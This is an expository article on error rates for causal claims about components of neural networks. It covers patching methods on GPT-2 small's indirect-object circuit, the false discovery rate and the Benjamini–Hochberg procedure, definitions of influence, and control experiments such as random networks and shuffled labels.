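# Estimating false discovery rates for causal claims about components of neural networks

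## Components, interventions and error rates

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Many of its findings are causal claims that one part of the network influences another part, or the output, during a task. Researchers usually reach these claims by testing hundreds or thousands of candidates and reporting the ones that pass, some of which are false. The false discovery rate, defined in 1995 for this kind of problem, is the expected share of reported claims that are false.

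### How one part of a transformer affects another

The usual test case is GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 124 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, but researchers have studied its internals for years. Like nearly all current language models, it is a transformer. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token coming next.

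The model holds a vector at every token position, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each of the twelve layers then computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since it does no computation itself and layers pass information to each other only through it.

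Each layer of GPT-2 small has twelve attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a function called softmax turns the results into weights that add up to one. The head then sums the values with those weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream at the query's position. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds the product to the stream.

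A component is any internal part of the network that an experimenter can intervene on, such as an attention head, a neuron, a whole layer block, or a learned feature (a pattern of activation that a separate training procedure has extracted). An edge is a direct connection between two components. For example, when a head in layer 7 adds a vector to the residual stream, that vector is still part of the sum from which a head in layer 9 computes its query. Changing the first head's output therefore changes the second head's input, without anything in layer 8 having to pass the change on.

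The architecture provides a possible edge from every head to every head in later layers, but an edge may carry nothing useful. A head in GPT-2 small works with only 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and as Elhage and colleagues point out, two heads can easily use separate parts of the stream and never interact. Researchers therefore need experiments to determine whether a candidate edge is real. A circuit is a set of components and edges that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour.

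### The indirect-object task

The best-studied behaviour of GPT-2 small is the completion of sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured success by the logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus that of the subject. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% on the same task, apparently using the stricter test of whether the right name is the model's first choice among all tokens.

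Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Their account has three main stages. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Four others (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) carry information about the repeated name to the end of the sentence, where it steers the "name mover" heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 away from "John", so that they copy "Mary" to the output. The first number in each label is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. A typical claim about an edge is that head 7.9 influences the query of head 9.9.

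### Ablation and patching

The crudest test of a component is ablation, which removes its contribution to see whether the behaviour suffers. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Later components may depend on that output having its usual average value, so zeroing it can do damage unrelated to the task, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference sentences. The choice of reference sentences can itself affect the findings. Theirs kept the templates but contained three unrelated names, so the average preserved the information that a name stood in a certain place, but not which name it was.

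Activation patching, which is more selective, replaces a component's activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) with its activation on another input. The experiment on head 9.9 goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the clean sentence about Mary and John, and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", and store the activations.
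3. Run the clean sentence again, but overwrite the output of head 9.9 with the stored value and let everything after it recompute.
4. Record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" once more. The change is the effect of the patch.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write this effect for a component n as

I(n) = L(x_clean | do(n ← n(x_corr))) − L(x_clean),

where L is the logit difference and "do", a notation from the theory of causal inference, marks an intervention. They define the component's contribution as the absolute value of I(n) averaged over many pairs of sentences.

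Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two sentences, so what the experiment can find depends on the pair. Changing all the names, as above, detects every component that handles names. Changing only the second "John" to "Mary" isolates the components that track who gives and who receives. Neither change would reveal a component that registers that some name should come next.

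The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. Noising, which puts corrupted activations into the clean run, tests whether a component is necessary, while denoising, which puts clean activations into the corrupted run, tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, noising one of them changes nothing, but denoising either one restores the behaviour. Something close to this happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over.

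### Path patching along one edge

Patching head 7.9 can affect everything downstream of it, so the result doesn't show which later component the effect ran through. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example with two components, A and B. A may act on the output through B, or it may act on the output directly while B only boosts or dampens the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

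Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, confines the change to one edge. To test the edge from head 7.9 to the query of head 9.9, the experimenter first stores the activations on the clean and the corrupted sentence. The experimenter then runs the model on the clean sentence, giving head 7.9 its corrupted output and freezing every other head at its clean output. This run yields the query that head 9.9 would compute if only the direct contribution of 7.9 had changed. In a last run on the clean sentence, the experimenter inserts that query into head 9.9, lets everything later recompute, and measures the logit difference. Path patching on the queries of the name movers together identified the four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

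A two-layer network shows the algebra. Let f0 and f1 be the layers, each adding its output to the stream. On input x the output is f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x. The input occurs four times, once for each path through the network. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give every occurrence its own copy:

f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0.

To test the edge from f0 to f1, one feeds the corrupted input to x3 and the clean input to the other three. If f1 does not use what f0 adds to the stream, the output stays the same. The same method works for any set of paths in any network that one can draw as a graph.

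Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which components the graph includes. In the experiments on the indirect-object task, the MLP blocks between the two heads recompute their outputs, so an effect that passes through an MLP still counts as direct. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat MLP blocks as components, so the same route consists of two edges in their graph.

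### Attribution scores

Patching takes at least one fresh run of the model per candidate and per pair of sentences. That is affordable for a few hundred heads and hopeless for the neurons of a large model: Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion of them, taking each token position separately, in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching replaces the experiment with an estimate. For an edge from component u to component v, the attribution score is

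s(u → v) = (u_corr − u_clean) · ∂L/∂v,

the change in u's output multiplied by the gradient, which is the rate at which the logit difference responds to small changes in v's input. Because the stream is a sum, a change in u's output is also a change in v's input, and the product estimates what patching the edge would do. Two forward runs and one backward run through the model give the scores of all edges at once.

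The estimate is a straight-line extrapolation and can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the scores with true patching effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The scores accounted for only 27% of the variance in the effects and were typically about twice as large as the true effects. They were evidently still useful for ranking edges, since keeping the highest-scoring edges recovered the circuits that people had found by hand better, overall, than a slower method based on real patching.

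Kramár and colleagues identify two ways in which attribution misses real effects, saturation and cancellation. In saturation, an attention weight is already close to one, so a small change in the key barely moves it and the gradient is near zero, although swapping in the whole corrupted key might change the weight a lot. In cancellation, a component's direct and indirect effects nearly offset each other, so a small error in estimating one of them can make the total look far smaller than it is. They propose ranking components by attribution score and then actually patching the top ones. This removes false positives, but components ranked too low are harder to recover.

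### False claims in a scan of 9,500 pairs

GPT-2 small has 144 heads. There are 66 ways to pick an earlier and a later layer, and each gives 12 × 12 pairs of heads, so there are 9,504 candidate edges from one head to another, or about 9,500. Suppose that 95 of them are real and that a researcher tests them all. The test detects a real edge 80% of the time and wrongly reports an absent one 5% of the time. (The 95, the 80% and the 5% are invented for illustration.) The expected counts are these:

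| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real edges | 76 | 19 | 95 |
| Absent edges | 470 | 8,935 | 9,405 |
| Total | 546 | 8,954 | 9,500 |

The error rates that describe this table have different denominators. The false positive rate is the share of absent edges that the test reports, here 470 of 9,405, or 5%. Power is the share of real edges that it reports, 76 of 95. The base rate is the share of all candidates that are real, 1%. The false discovery proportion is the share of reported edges that are false, 470 of 546, or 86%. It is the only one of these rates that measures how far a reader can trust the list of reported edges.

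Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, turned this proportion into an error rate. Let V be the number of false claims and R the number of all claims. Nobody knows V in a real study, and both numbers would vary if one repeated the study on fresh data. The false discovery rate is the average of the proportion over such repetitions:

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)].

The maximum in the denominator sets the proportion to zero when there are no claims at all. (Strictly, the 86% is a ratio of expected counts and not the expectation of a ratio, but with hundreds of claims the two almost coincide.)

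The older standard was the family-wise error rate, the probability that V is at least 1. In the running example it is practically 100%. The Bonferroni correction keeps it below 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so here it accepts an edge only if its p-value is at most about 0.000005. Many weak but real edges would miss that threshold. Such strictness makes sense when a single error would ruin the conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg had other cases in mind, such as screening chemicals for possible drugs, where a few false leads are tolerable but too many burden the follow-up work. A list of candidate edges awaiting closer experiments is a similar case.

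The FDR is high mainly because so few of the tested edges are real. With the same test and 950 real edges instead of 95, it would be about 36%, and with 4,750 it would be about 6%. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) argued that a finding in any field of science is less likely to be true the more relationships the field tests and the less it preselects them. Finer graphs make the problem worse. The graph that Conmy and colleagues built for GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, of which their search algorithm kept 68 for a task about comparing years. On a graph of that size, a method with a 1% false positive rate would be expected to include about 320 false edges.

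### Why a p-value is not an error rate for claims

A researcher who patches one edge on a few hundred pairs of sentences gets an average effect and a measure of its spread. The p-value is the probability of an average at least that far from zero if the edge had no effect. The FDR is instead the share of a study's reported edges that have no effect. Calculating it from p-values also requires the base rate and the power.

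The gap is wide even for a single test. According to Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, anyone who claims a discovery at p = 0.05 will be wrong at least 30% of the time. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, calculated that p = 0.001 in a well-powered experiment favours a real effect by almost 100 to 1, but that the risk of a false positive is still 8% if only one hypothesis in ten is true. In the running example, only one edge in a hundred is real. Prior odds of 1 to 99 and evidence of 100 to 1 roughly cancel, so an edge with p = 0.001 would be about as likely to be absent as real.

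Those papers are about interpreting a single experiment. In *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, Colquhoun (2015) granted that "false discovery rate" may have been the wrong term for that purpose, because work on multiple comparisons uses it in a different context.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg also gave a simple way to keep the FDR at or below a chosen level q. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th smallest with a limit of (i/m) × q. The researcher then finds the largest i at which the p-value does not exceed its limit, and reports that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values.

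Take five candidate edges with the invented p-values 0.004, 0.021, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.41, and let q be 0.05.

| Rank i | p-value | Limit (i/5) × 0.05 | Within its limit? | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.02 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | no | no |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.05 | no | no |

The largest rank whose p-value is within its limit is 3, so the procedure reports the first three edges, including the second, which misses its own limit. Bonferroni, with a threshold of 0.01 for every edge, would report one edge. Testing each edge at 0.05 without correction would report four.

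The limit slides because, on average, at most m × t absent edges pass at a threshold t. If R edges pass, m × t / R is a cautious estimate of the share that are false, and the procedure uses the highest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below q. At t = 0.028 the estimate is 5 × 0.028 / 3, or 4.7%. At t = 0.045 it is 5 × 0.045 / 4, or 5.6%, which exceeds q. In the scan of 9,500 pairs, a threshold of 0.05 gives 475 / 546, or 87%, so the procedure would use a far lower threshold.

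The guarantee applies to the average share of false claims over repeated studies. Any particular list may contain a larger share, and the guarantee implies nothing about any particular edge on it. The 1995 proof also assumes that the tests are independent, which may not be true for edges that share a head.

Interpretability researchers have been slow to adopt the method. Asiaee (2026) warns in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that uncorrected confidence intervals are too optimistic when researchers scan many components and select the best-looking result. Asiaee recommends reporting Bonferroni-corrected intervals for now and names control of the false discovery rate as the immediate next step.

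## What would make a claim of influence false

A false discovery rate is undefined until the researcher has said what would make a claim false. The scan of 9,500 pairs started from 95 edges known to be real, but no network comes with a list of its real edges. Whether an edge is real depends on what the researcher means by influence, and the same edge can be real under one reasonable definition and not under another.

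### Influence as a quantity

The claim that A influences B can be true or false only once it refers to a number. Asiaee writes such numbers as an average,

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π.

Here D is the distribution of inputs, such as sentences from the 15 indirect-object templates. Π is the distribution of interventions, which for a single edge means the rule for choosing corrupted sentences. Y is the measured outcome, such as the change in logit difference from path-patching the edge. Statisticians call a target quantity like θ an estimand. The claim also needs a smallest effect δ that counts, so that "A influences B" means |θ| > δ. An edge is false if a method reports it although |θ| ≤ δ.

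Changing any of these four choices changes the claim. Asiaee removed half the units from one layer of an image classifier, then swapped the values of some remaining units for values from another image and measured how often the pruned network agreed with the original. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best pruned network agreed with the original in 99% of trials. At a 50% chance, it agreed in 69%. The claim that this network is "at least 90% faithful" is therefore true at the 10% swap rate but not at 50%.

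*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a starker case. The small open model Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting twelve selected neurons to zero cut the margin between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions barely changed the margin. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the answer relies on and apparently no information about the particular capital. The claim that these neurons influence the answer is therefore true if Π consists of zeroing but false if it consists of swaps between questions.

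Interventions also differ in strength. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that help a model judge statements true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in a single fact. Their scale λ runs from +1, where a neuron keeps its natural value, to −1, where it takes its value from the partner statement. Zeroing the neuron lands at a different λ for each prompt, so an average over zero ablations mixes weak and strong interventions. They instead describe a downstream unit's contribution to the verdict as

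E(λ) = own + γλ,

and treat the slope γ as the strength of the coupling. Between −1 and +1 the relation was close to a straight line. Beyond −1 it levelled off, so even the slope is a claim about a stated range.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

A change in a component can reach the output by several routes, and a definition of influence must specify which ones count. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of attention heads that help models continue ordered sequences, describes the standard measurements. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect. To measure the direct effect, one runs the model unchanged, then subtracts the head's output from the final residual stream and adds the replacement. To measure the indirect effect, one replaces the head's output during the run and restores the original at the end, leaving only the response of later components.

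Direct and total effects can differ a great deal. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 logits on the correct token, whose ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2 because later components make up the other 0.3. With δ at 0.3, the head's direct effect counts as influence but its total effect does not. Conversely, components at earlier token positions can have a total effect but, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes, no direct effect on the final prediction, because attention must first carry their information to the last position. A definition based on direct effects would therefore exclude the heads that detect the second "John", even though the indirect-object circuit depends on them.

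For an edge from A to B there is a further choice, between the effect on B's activation and the effect on the output through B. A small network with invented weights shows how far apart they can be:

C = A

B = 2A + C

y = A + max(B − 4, 0)

B affects the output y only when B exceeds 4. The corrupted value of A is 0, and the table shows the changes caused by patching it in.

| What the researcher measures | Input with A = 1 | Input with A = 2 |
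|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on B (C stays frozen) | −2 | −4 |
| Total effect on B (C recomputes) | −3 | −6 |
| Effect on y along the edge A → B | 0 | −2 |
| Total effect on y | −1 | −4 |

When A is 1, patching the edge lowers B from 3 to 1 but leaves y unchanged, so the edge is real only if the outcome is B's activation. When A is 2, patching changes both B and y, so the edge is real for either outcome. If A is 1 for nine inputs in ten and 2 for the rest, patching the edge changes y by −0.2 on average, which counts as influence if δ is 0.1 but not if δ is 0.5. If B were 2A − 2C, A would still have a direct effect on B but no total effect, because its effect through C would cancel the direct one.

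An effect on B need not become an effect on the output, because causal dependence does not always pass along a chain, as Mueller (2024) explains in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

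Requiring every edge to change the output can therefore remove the steps that explain a result. Earlier researchers had found a learned feature in the small language model Pythia 70M that promotes the next item in a numbered list, but no edges leading into it. Mueller repeated the search with this feature's activation as the outcome. In the new circuit, features for single numbers fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. The circuit also contained features for numbers inside citations, which may have more to do with the test texts than with counting. Mueller recommends keeping at least some of these local edges when the aim is to explain a behaviour. For editing or pruning a model, effects on the output may be enough.

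### Effects that cancel across inputs

An edge can help on some sentences and hurt on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the faithfulness score of Wang and colleagues can hide such effects because it is a difference between two averages. Suppose that patching restores 40% of the gap between the corrupted and the clean result on half of the inputs, and widens the gap by 40% on the other half. The plain average is 0. The average of absolute values, which Kramár and colleagues use, is 0.4. Asiaee sets negative scores to zero before averaging, which gives 0.2. The same edge can therefore appear to have no effect, a strong effect or a moderate one, depending on a processing step that a reader could easily miss.

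Taking absolute values stops positive and negative effects from cancelling, but it also makes the average effect nonzero for almost every edge. A trained network is normally deterministic, so a patch has an exact effect on each input, and the only randomness is in the choice of inputs. The average absolute effect is zero only if the patch changes nothing on any input.

### Why "exactly zero" is the wrong standard

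The usual null hypothesis is that an effect is exactly zero. In GPT-2 small, heads read the residual stream through matrices with almost no zero entries, so nearly all of the 9,504 edges between heads must have some effect, however small. By that standard, almost no report of an edge can be false, and the FDR would be close to zero but uninformative.

In an invented example, an edge changes the logit difference by 0.004 on average, about a thousandth of the model's usual 3.56, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across sentence pairs. With 400 pairs, the standard error is 0.01 and the effect can't be distinguished from zero. Running 40,000 pairs instead reduces the standard error to 0.001 and the p-value to about 0.00006, which makes the edge a discovery.

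Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 downstream units and found that 68 had slopes different from zero, controlling the FDR at 5%. That limits the expected share of the 68 whose slope is exactly zero, but not the share whose slope is too small to matter. Six of the other 13 units narrowly missed the threshold, so a larger sample might well have added them.

Setting a minimum effect size, δ, fixes the test. The researcher tests the hypothesis |θ| ≤ δ and reports an edge only if its whole confidence interval lies above δ or below −δ. More data then gives stronger evidence that a weak edge falls below the threshold, instead of causing it to be reported. Stricter thresholds require more data. Asiaee needed 102 samples to establish that a set of 13 heads restores at least 90% of the indirect-object behaviour, and 357 samples to establish at least 95%.

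Researchers have to choose δ, because nothing in the network determines it. Mueller calls the thresholds in circuit research arbitrary and objects that they turn a graded quantity into a yes-or-no verdict. Some tasks offer a natural cut-off, such as whether an intervention flips the model's preferred answer, which Yavuz uses. With a lower δ, more edges in the scan would count as real, so the same test on the same network would have a lower FDR, provided that it detected the weaker edges equally well. The FDR fell for the same reason when the number of real edges rose from 95 to 950. A researcher who sees the scores before choosing δ can therefore choose it to get a preferred error rate.

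### Components that back each other up

Ablation can miss causes in a network with redundant parts. Mueller illustrates this with a standard philosophical puzzle in which two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if you take away one throw, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause.

The choice between noising and denoising matters most here. Suppose components A and D are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one.

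| Output | Loss when noising A | Gain when denoising A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: max(A, D) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND: min(A, D) | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Sum: A + D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) label a circuit edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. In GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one OR edge did little. The OR result follows partly from the definition, since an edge gets that label only if noising missed it. Some ADDER edges are also mislabeled unless the two searches return circuits of similar size.

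The last column of the table comes from Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They prove that noising and denoising estimate different causal quantities, related by

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction.

The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on the activations in the rest of the network. Restoring name mover head 9.9 in the corrupted run (denoising) adds 2.575 to the logit difference, but corrupting it in the clean run (noising) lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. The interaction accounts for the difference of 2.281 between these effects. The head ranks first among all heads by one measure and twelfth by the other. With δ at 0.5, the claim "head 9.9 influences the output" is true under denoising and false under noising.

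The two rankings disagree about more than one head. When the corrupted sentence contains three unrelated names, the rankings have a correlation of 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. When the corruption swaps the two names instead, the correlation in GPT-2 small is 0.92. The interaction shrinks as the corrupted sentence becomes more like the original, and it is zero when effects are additive.

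Some effects appear only after other components have been disabled. Corrupting the backup head 10.2 lowers performance by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 once the name movers are disabled. This head is nearly irrelevant if influence is defined on the intact model, but it counts if the definition allows for damage elsewhere. Mueller would include a component if removing it hurts the behaviour or if injecting its activation produces the behaviour. That rule catches many backups, but it also gives every absent edge two chances to pass by mistake, so the statistical test has to allow for both. It is less clear how often the problem arises. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet shown truly simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, as opposed to backups that take over, and that most joint effects seem to be additive.

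The claim that a group of neurons influences an answer can be true even if some of the neurons do nothing. Yavuz changed three small models' answer to a question about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by patching twelve neurons in each model with activations from a simpler question. Four of the twelve were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. Anyone counting false claims therefore has to specify whether they are counting claims about groups or about individual neurons.

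### Estimation and identification

Even a fully specified claim can go wrong in two ways. The sample may be too small to estimate the right quantity well, or the researcher may precisely measure a quantity that doesn't answer the question. The second is a problem of identification. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence, together with stated assumptions, rules out other values of it. Testing head 9.9 on a million more sentences would narrow the interval around 0.294, but it would not move the estimate towards 2.575, which is the answer to a different question.

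Asiaee says that confidence bounds solve only the estimation problem. The same is true of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits only errors about the quantity the tests measure.

Neural networks are easier to study than most subjects in one respect, because a researcher can set any activation, run the model again and see what a particular patch does. The uncertain step is inferring the mechanism from that effect. The forum post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* gives a toy example. It scores candidate subcircuits on whether they restore the behaviour in a corrupted run and whether corrupting them destroys it, then applies the same tests to the rest of the network. One set of components clearly scored best, but all the variants of its edges that the post compares got the same scores. The experiments therefore showed which components mattered, but not which edges did.

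### The call to disclose assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to state what this step relies on. For activation patching they name three assumptions: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, the patch does not activate dormant parallel ones, and the metric captures the property of interest. A high faithfulness score tests none of these, they argue, and papers often present such scores as if they did. Their protocol asks authors to

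- state in the abstract whether the claim is causal,
- name the identification strategy,
- list the assumptions in a numbered section,
- test each core assumption, or say what finding would count against it, and
- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

The evidence that papers omit identification assumptions or substitute validation scores for them is weak. One person coded ten papers chosen by hand. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five used a validation score as causal support without distinguishing between the two, and three more did so partly. Two people then coded 30 papers and found no such section in any of them, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so this result was almost certain in advance. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers substituted a score for an assumption, depending on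 how one resolves the coders' disagreements. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.56 for the type of claim and 0.52 for falsifiability, but only 0.43 for substitution and 0.26 for disclosure.

Lin and Liu also complain that Wang and colleagues never addressed the worry about parallel pathways. That seems unfair, since Wang and colleagues reported that other heads took over when they knocked out the name movers. But they did not list the absence of such pathways as an assumption.

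As Lin and Liu say, the case for disclosure does not depend on these counts. They answer three objections to the principle. The first is that interpretability is engineering and not causal science. They reply that authors who see it that way can avoid the requirement by dropping the causal vocabulary. The second is that formal disclosure is premature, and they reply that they prescribe no particular causal framework. They take more seriously the third objection, that authors will paste in boilerplate, and leave it to reviewers to tell a real assumption from a perfunctory one.

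### Comparing claims with methods

Joshi and colleagues audited the wording of claims on a larger scale. They used the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder: association (A goes with B), intervention (changing A changes B) and counterfactual (on this very input, B would have been different if A had been). They gave each of 186 claims from 50 papers one rung for its method and one for its language. Training a classifier to read a concept off the activations is on rung 1, and patching and ablation are on rung 2. Words such as "encodes", "performs" and "the circuit" put a claim's language on rung 3. A claim has a gap if its language is on a higher rung than its method.

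Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% had a gap, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%. The gap rate averaged 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied papers. Leaving out gaps that rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb lowered the overall rate to 47%. None of these figures estimates a false discovery rate, because a claim can be worded too strongly and still be true. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

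Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations under human oversight, and seven models, including Opus again, then classified the same claims with a fixed prompt. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.66 for the method's rung and 0.56 for the claim's rung. Only the first met the standard of 0.6 that the researchers had set beforehand. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large, and Opus found 42% on its second pass. The models probably learned from much of the same literature, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. People checked 43 claims against the original papers and found nothing to correct in 84% of them.

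Part of the disagreement is about what authors mean. The codebook counts "may encode" the same as "encodes", and many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that one can read the information off the activations. The line between rungs 2 and 3 is also debatable for a deterministic network, because one can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see what would have happened. Joshi and colleagues reply that a counterfactual also needs a model of what stays fixed, but they list when patching supplies one as an open question. Of the 99 gaps, 76 are a single rung, and most of those run from 2 to 3. The objection about rungs 2 and 3 doesn't remove the other 23 gaps, which are two rungs. But a typical two-rung gap is a classifier result reported as what the model "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors classes that word as a claim of association only.

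## Null distributions and control experiments

Calculating a p-value requires the null distribution, which is the distribution of scores among edges that are not real. Researchers studying an ordinary trained network have no list of such edges, so they usually run the same analysis on a stand-in that lacks the claimed property. Four kinds of stand-in are common.

| Stand-in | What stays the same | What changes | False claims it can expose |
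|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical null | How strongly each component reads and writes along its own directions | The angle between the two components, through a random rotation | Two components are aligned, when chance explains the match |
| Random network | The architecture, inputs and analysis | Some or all of the weights | Training created a structure that the inputs already contain |
| Shuffled inputs or labels | The trained network and the analysis | Which label goes with which input, or which tokens fill the prompt | The best of many candidates is special, or a component carries a rule when it only carries a token |
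| Matched random components | The network, inputs and intervention, and the number and layers of the components | Which components the researcher intervenes on | These components matter, when any others would have done as well |

### Random networks and the dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case where a complete analysis returns an explanation of a system that contains no relevant mechanism.

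A network with random weights is such a system. The paper's first example is BERT, an older language model from Google, with all its weights randomised. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in its activations correlated at p < 0.05 with whether the review was positive. These correlations were weak, and a correction for multiple comparisons would probably remove them, as with the salmon. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property off the activations, also beat guessing on the random BERT. Correction doesn't help here, because the activations do contain information about tone. The words of a review indicate its tone, and random layers scramble the words without erasing them. A probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network learned to represent tone.

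The proposed remedy is to analyse many randomised copies of the network in exactly the same way as the original. If T is the strength of the finding, such as the probe's accuracy, and B is the number of copies, then

p = (1 + number of copies whose T is at least the original's) / (B + 1).

Adding 1 to both counts treats the original as one more draw. This keeps the risk of a false alarm at or below the chosen level for any number of copies B, but p can never fall below 1/(B + 1), or about 0.01 for 100 copies. That minimum is low enough for a single probe. In the scan of 9,500 pairs, however, the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for a list of 76 edges is 0.0004, so testing every edge separately would take about 2,500 random networks.

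The paper reports three experiments, each with 100 randomised copies of the network. In the first, probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer differed significantly from the copies, although the later layers showed a rising trend. In the second, on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the copies. The third used the small model Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the copies kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that encode the input tokens, and only the layers above them were randomised. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, whereas the trained layers improved it slightly and finished about 25 standard deviations above the copies. The trained layers therefore do improve the prediction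 of location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

Randomising every weight is the least targeted control. A researcher can instead reinitialise one block to see whether that block's training matters, rotate the activations at one layer, or use a checkpoint from partway through training. Several of these take no more compute than a single run of the network.

These experiments tested probes, and the method doesn't transfer well to edges. A GPT-2 with random weights has no stable preference for "Mary" over "John", so patching its heads would barely change the logit difference, and the effect of nearly any edge in the trained model would seem large by comparison. Random networks are more useful for checking methods that search for a circuit and then score how well it fits. The paper cites exhaustive searches of toy models that found many incompatible explanations, even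 for random networks. It calls passing the random-network test a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well and the test doesn't distinguish between them.

### Shuffled labels and shuffled tokens

Shuffling, which leaves the trained network unchanged, is mainly used to correct for selection. If none of GPT-2's 144 heads had any effect on a task and their scores were independent, the highest-scoring head would still be more than two standard deviations above the mean about 96% of the time. A researcher who picked that head and tested it as if it were the only one would therefore nearly always get a false positive.

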